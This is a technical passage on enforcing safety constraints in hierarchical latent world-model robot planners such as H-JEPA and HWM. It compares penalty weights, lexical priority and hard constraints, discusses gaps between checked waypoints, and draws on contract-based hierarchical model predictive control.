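Control engineers call the linear version an exact penalty. *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024), a paper on model predictive control (MPC), states that a large enough penalty weight gives the same best plan as a hard constraint, provided that some plan satisfies the constraint. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost* (2026) uses this result to turn a comfort limit in building control into a cost.

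A large enough weight for a JEPA planner is hard to know in advance because H-JEPA's task cost is a squared distance, which changes faster the farther the robot is from its goal. If latent distance behaved like distance in metres, moving from 10 metres away to 9 would lower the cost by 19, while moving from 1 metre away to the goal would lower it by only 1. A weight that keeps the robot safe near the goal could therefore be too small at the start of the trip.

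The weight also has to differ between levels, because each level of H-JEPA has its own latent space with its own scale of distances. In addition, a guardrail that sums costs along the trajectory counts a long violation more often at level 1 than at level 4. A violation lasting 40 simulator steps covers eight level-1 states but only one level-4 state, so the same weight would penalise it eight times as heavily at level 1.

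An engineer could make the guardrail weight very large at every level. This would be harmless if the guardrails were perfect, but a readout error can give a safe plan a guardrail cost of 0.01. With a weight of 1,000, that error adds 10 to the plan's total cost, so the planner would reject useful plans because of noise.

### When no plan is acceptable

Lexical priority, like a hard constraint, removes the need to choose a weight. The planner compares plans by guardrail cost first and uses the task cost only to break ties, the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second.

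The two methods differ when every available plan breaks the rule. Suppose a delivery robot is skidding towards a glass cabinet. One plan hits the cabinet hard, with a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 2. Another only scrapes it, with a task cost of 6 and a guardrail cost of 1.

| Method | Safe subgoal (4, 0) or unsafe subgoal (1, 2) | Hard hit (1, 2) or scrape (6, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with weight 1 | Unsafe, 3 against 4 | Hard hit, 3 against 7 |
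| Penalty with weight 10 | Safe, 4 against 21 | Scrape, 16 against 21 |
| Hard constraint | Safe | No plan |
| Lexical priority | Safe | Scrape |

In the second case, a planner with a hard constraint has no plan to send to the motors, and the robot continues to skid. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) calls this a well-known limitation and says an auxiliary controller has to take over. This can happen even with sensible constraints, because disturbances, model errors or state-estimation errors can leave the system with no permitted plan. A planner that uses a penalty instead always produces a plan. As the penalty's weight grows, that plan approaches the one with the smallest violation, so a large exact penalty and lexical priority usually lead to similar choices.

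Ranking is more useful when several rules conflict. In *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025), the designer ranks the combinations of constraints that the controller may relax, and the controller relaxes the least important ones first. For example, the controller could let a car cross a lane marking before letting it come too close to a pedestrian. For each combination, a neural network predicts whether relaxing those constraints would make a plan possible.

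*Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (2025) uses a similar algorithm, which stops with a failure if its conditions for relaxing constraints do not hold, so a system that ranks its constraints also needs a fallback. *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control* (2025) also covers ranking constraints.

Lexical priority can be too strict when the guardrail cost is noisy. If two plans have guardrail costs of 0.001 and 0.002, the planner picks the first, even if the second would finish an hour sooner and the difference is only readout error. A guardrail cost that is exactly zero outside the danger zone mostly avoids this, because all clearly safe plans then tie. Otherwise, engineers can set a tolerance and treat all costs below it as equal.

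HWM already ranks sampled action sequences, so to adopt lexical priority it would only need to sort them by guardrail cost first. H-JEPA follows the gradient of a single total cost, so it would need two searches, one to minimise the guardrail cost and another to lower the task cost without raising the guardrail cost.

### Harm between the waypoints

None of these methods helps with harm that occurs between the states a guardrail evaluates. In the AntMaze tests by Zhang and colleagues, the expert controller averaged 82 simulator steps from start to goal. The next table shows how many states H-JEPA would predict along a trip of that length.

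| Level | Simulator steps between states | States on an 82-step trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 20 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 2 |

Replanning adds more checks, but they are unevenly spaced. The AntMaze model with four levels replans every 10 steps. At the start of an episode, level 4 predicts up to three of its own steps ahead, and each lower level predicts two of its own. If every predicted state had a guardrail, one planning cycle would check the states predicted for 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 120 steps ahead. Ten steps later, the pattern would repeat from the new position. Levels 2 to 4 would therefore check only steps that are multiples of ten. For example, only level 1 would check step 25, and only once, five steps before the robot reaches it.

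In the following example, every subgoal is safe, but the path between them is not. A robot drives along a corridor at 10 centimetres per step, with the same strides and replanning as H-JEPA, but level 4 looks only two steps ahead. An open floor hatch spans the corridor between 2.2 and 2.8 metres from the start. Every level has a perfect guardrail that rejects any state in which the robot's centre is over the hatch. The table lists the positions, in metres, that the guardrails check in each planning cycle.

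| Robot's position | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 1.0 | 1.0, 2.0 | 2.0, 4.0 | 4.0, 8.0 |
| 1 | 1.5, 2.0 | 2.0, 3.0 | 3.0, 5.0 | 5.0, 9.0 |
| 2 | **2.5**, 3.0 | 3.0, 4.0 | 4.0, 6.0 | 6.0, 10.0 |

In the first two cycles, all checked positions are safe, and the robot drives towards the hatch. In the third cycle, the level-1 guardrail rejects the state at 2.5 metres, but by then the hatch is only 20 centimetres away. The robot avoids it if it can stop within 10 centimetres, but falls in if it needs 30. If the hatch were narrower, from 2.1 to 2.4 metres, it would lie between two level-1 states and no guardrail would ever reject the route.

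Level-1 guardrails thus prevent harm that shows up in a level-1 state while the robot still has time to react. In this example, level 1 plans only one metre ahead, so its guardrails can't protect against a hazard that the robot must start avoiding earlier, like the flooding tunnel.

Single-level planners have gaps too. The guarantee that Kim and colleagues prove for JEPA-Shield covers only the boundaries between blocks of actions. It also assumes that the robot starts with a safe backup plan and carries out the returned plan without replanning.

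Engineers can close the gaps by enlarging each hazard. If the robot travels at most a distance $L$ between two checks, every point on its path lies within $L/2$ of a checked position, so a margin of $L/2$ around the hazard is enough. The margin would be 25 centimetres at level 1 and 2 metres at level 4. At level 4, the enlarged hatch would extend from 0.2 to 4.8 metres, so the guardrail would reject the waypoint at 4 metres before the robot moved. However, a 2-metre margin around the walls would rule out every corridor less than 4 metres wide.

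This margin would be harder to choose for HWM because its coarse steps have no fixed length. In the robot-arm version from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, one prediction can span almost any time up to four seconds. If the gripper moves at 0.25 metres per second, engineers would have to assume a metre of travel between checks and enlarge every hazard by half a metre.

Alternatively, the upper guardrail could evaluate the whole stretch between two waypoints. Engineers would train it to predict, from both waypoint states and the macro-action, whether a violation occurred at any of the 40 steps in between. Like any readout trained on recordings, it would be reliable only while level 1 behaved as it did in those recordings.

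Such a guardrail would probably return a risk, and small risks add up along the path. If it accepts every stretch with a risk of up to 1 percent and the risks are independent, a trip of two stretches can have a total risk of about 2 percent, and a trip of sixteen about 15 percent. To limit the risk of the whole trip, the planner would have to track the total.

### A blocked subgoal that comes back

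HWM and H-JEPA plan from the top down, so a failed search at one level produces a bad subgoal that misdirects all the levels beneath it. Li and colleagues call this "top-down subgoal corruption". If a level-1 guardrail blocks the subgoal, the upper level gets no feedback and proposes it again, as it did when the grid robot had vases on both routes.

Suppose a hospital robot can reach a ward through door A or door B, and there is broken glass in doorway A. Level 1 has a hard constraint against driving over broken glass, but the level-2 state does not include the glass.

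1. Level 2 compares the routes. Its best plan through A ends with a squared distance of 1 from the goal, and its best plan through B ends with 9. It picks A and sets the subgoal in doorway A.
2. Level 1 finds no permitted way to reach the subgoal. The closest permitted position is just in front of the glass, so the robot drives there.
3. The robot takes a new image and plans again. It is now closer to A and farther from B, so the costs are 0.8 and 10. Level 2 picks A again.
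4. Level 1 finds that the best permitted plan is to stay where it is.

The last two steps repeat until someone sweeps up the glass or the robot runs out of time. H-JEPA plans from scratch each cycle, so it keeps no record of the failed attempt. Driving up to the obstacle also makes the blocked route look better relative to the open one.

The same behaviour would be sensible if a person were walking through doorway A, because the doorway would be clear again in a few seconds. Level 1 predicts only ten simulator steps ahead, which is too short to tell a temporary blockage from a permanent one.

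### Passing the cost upward

Level 2 could keep several plans with different first subgoals, and level 1 could try to refine each one and return the cost. H-JEPA makes this fairly convenient because level 1 measures its distance from the subgoal in level 2's latent space, so the planner can add that distance to level 2's task cost without converting units.

In the example, suppose the robot can reach the subgoal towards door B exactly, but its best permitted plan for door A ends at a squared distance of 4 from the subgoal. The totals are 4.8 for A and 10 for B, so the robot still picks A. The returned cost therefore needs a large enough weight, like a guardrail cost, or the planner has to exclude any subgoal that level 1 can't reach.

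Timings published by Li and colleagues show roughly how much time this would take. On AntMaze with two levels, the original planner takes 78.9 seconds per episode, including 47.6 at level 2 and 28.3 at level 1. Trying five subgoals in each cycle would add about 113 seconds per episode if each level 1 search took as long as it does now. With Li and colleagues' learned proposals, an episode would take about 11 seconds instead of 5.7, so the extra checks are practical with a fast planner. But in a hierarchy with four levels, trying five alternatives at each of the three upper levels would require 125 searches at level 1.

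Storing the blocked subgoal and penalising similar ones for a while takes less compute, but it is hard to decide what counts as similar. If the penalty covers too small a region, level 2 proposes a point slightly to the left in the same doorway, while too large a region may also exclude door B. The planner also has to delete the entry after some time, because level 2 has no information about whether the glass is still there.

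### Searching all levels together

For two levels, the joint search that LeCun suggests could take the form

$$\min_{a^{(1)},\, a^{(2)}} \big\| \hat z_{H_2}^{(2)} - g^{(2)} \big\|^2 + \mu \big\| E^{(2)}\big(\hat z_{s_2}^{(1)}\big) - \hat z_1^{(2)} \big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{s_2} G^{(1)}\big(\hat z_t^{(1)}\big)$$

The first term is the distance to the goal, the second is the distance between the subgoal and the state that level 1 reaches, and the third is the level-1 guardrail cost. The top-down procedure fixes the subgoal $\hat z_1^{(2)}$ before level 1 starts its search. Here the subgoal can still change, so the glass in doorway A can affect the upper plan.

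Gradient descent might still not find door B, because it changes the plan in small steps and a wall separates the two doors. A search that starts with door A would probably end with a subgoal beside the glass, so the planner would need starting candidates for both routes. If $\mu$ is too small, level 2 keeps its plan through door A, level 1 stops in front of the glass, and the search accepts the mismatch.

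The formula covers only the level-1 path to the first subgoal, so it would not detect glass in a second doorway further on. To cover that doorway, level 1 would have to predict the entire trip, which for an average AntMaze trip would take about sixteen consecutive predictions per candidate instead of two.

### Falling back to a safe action

A fallback like the one in Zhong and colleagues' system can keep the robot safe during the disagreement, but it doesn't determine which route to take. The fallback must also be safe in the robot's current situation. Standing still, for example, is safe in front of broken glass but not on a railway crossing.

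The remedies work best together. The robot can stop immediately, test other subgoals if the next few cycles fail, and call someone if no subgoal works. This requires a record of failed attempts, which neither HWM nor H-JEPA keeps.

### Planning with a contract between levels

Classical control offers a way to prevent such disagreements. Kögel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Hierarchical Model Predictive Control and Planning for Autonomous Systems*, combine a slow planner with a fast controller and prove that the vehicle avoids all obstacles under stated conditions. The proof rests on an agreement between the two levels, which they call a contract. It sets how far the vehicle may be from its planned position when the planner runs again:

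$$x\big((k_p+1)M\big) - x_p(k_p+1) \in \mathbb{Z}_i$$

$x$ is the vehicle's real state, $x_p$ is the planned state, and $k_p$ is the index of the planning step. The controller makes $M$ moves during each planning step. $\mathbb{Z}_i$ is the set of permitted errors in operating mode $i$, such as slow or fast driving. Engineers calculate this set before the vehicle moves.

A one-dimensional example shows how they can do this. Suppose the controller halves the position error $e$ at every step, while wind and other disturbances $w$ add up to 10 centimetres in either direction:

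$$e_{k+1} = 0.5\, e_k + w_k, \qquad |w_k| \leq 0.1$$

If the error is at most 0.2 metres now, it will be at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 metres at the next step, and it will stay within that limit as long as the bound on $w$ holds. The permitted errors therefore range from −0.2 to 0.2 metres. If disturbances reach 20 centimetres at higher speed, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.4 metres.

The planner enlarges every obstacle by the error limit of the chosen mode. A gap 60 centimetres wide then leaves 20 centimetres for the planned path in slow mode and nothing in fast mode, so the planner can choose a path through the gap in slow mode or around it in fast mode. Unlike a design that leaves fast hazards to level 1, this one doesn't require the controller to have obstacle information, because staying within the error limit is enough to avoid the obstacles.

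Kögel and colleagues also check safety between waypoints. In their simulation, the planner runs every 0.5 seconds and the controller every 0.05 seconds. The planner may choose only paths that are safe at the nine controller steps between planning steps as well. The vehicle moves at most 1.5 metres per second along each axis, so it travels no more than 7.5 centimetres along an axis between checks.

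Finally, every plan has to end in a state where the vehicle can remain safely, such as a place where it can stop. In the next cycle, the planner can then reuse the rest of the old plan and add a safe final step. So if a plan exists at the start, one exists in every later cycle, a property control theorists call recursive feasibility. Under these conditions, the controller always has a permitted way to follow the plan, so level 1 can never block a subgoal.

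Kögel and colleagues tested the method only on a simulated four-rotor drone. With a single mode and 15 planning steps, it found no way around the obstacle. With 30 steps it found one, but computing a plan took up to 60 seconds when only half a second was available. Adding a second mode let the drone reach its goal by a direct route. The drone also avoided the obstacles in strong wind that the controller did not explicitly account for, though the proof does not cover that test. Later research on hierarchies of this kind includes *Embedded Hierarchical MPC for Autonomous Navigation* (2024).

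### Which assumptions fail for a learned model

Zhang and colleagues cite this work and note that classical hierarchical control relies on supplied equations of motion and hand-designed abstractions. H-JEPA learns both from data, which lets it plan from camera images, but it does not meet the conditions the proof requires.

| Condition | Kögel and colleagues' planner | H-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Equations of motion | Linear, with known coefficients | A trained network |
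| Agreement between levels | The planner's equation is the controller's equation applied $M$ times | Each level has its own predictor |
| Disturbances | Within a known limit for each mode | No guaranteed limit on prediction errors |
| Reachability | A standard test on the coefficients | No test of whether the robot can reach a subgoal |
| States between waypoints | All safe at the controller's time step | Not predicted at the upper level |
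| End of the plan | A state in which the vehicle can stay safe | The predicted state closest to the goal |
| Obstacles | Known shapes at known positions | Whatever the latent state retains |

The lack of a limit on prediction errors is the most serious problem. Kögel and colleagues say the controller could in principle have nonlinear dynamics, so a JEPA's nonlinearity alone would not rule out a similar proof. But without a limit on the errors, engineers can't calculate $\mathbb{Z}_i$ or determine how much the planner should enlarge the obstacles. Test drives can't establish such a limit, and calibration gives only a margin that holds with a stated probability. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their JEPA world model doesn't provide a safety guarantee.

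The separate predictors add another source of disagreement. In the classical system, the planner and the controller calculate the same path from the same plan, apart from disturbances. In H-JEPA, level 2 could predict that a macro-action takes the robot through a door while level 1 predicts that the corresponding motor commands take it into the door frame. Training fits both predictors to the recordings but doesn't force them to agree on a new plan.

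Engineers could still use parts of the classical design. They could require every plan to end at a standstill, and have the upper level set a speed limit and a physical corridor along with each subgoal. A conventional controller would then use measured positions to keep the robot inside the corridor. These constraints would not depend on the latent space, so they would remain valid after the world model is retrained.

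The guarantee would cover only rules about where the robot goes and how fast, and only obstacles already on the map. The set of obstacles in Kögel and colleagues' formulas does not change over time, so the guarantee does not cover a person who steps into the corridor after the planner has approved it.
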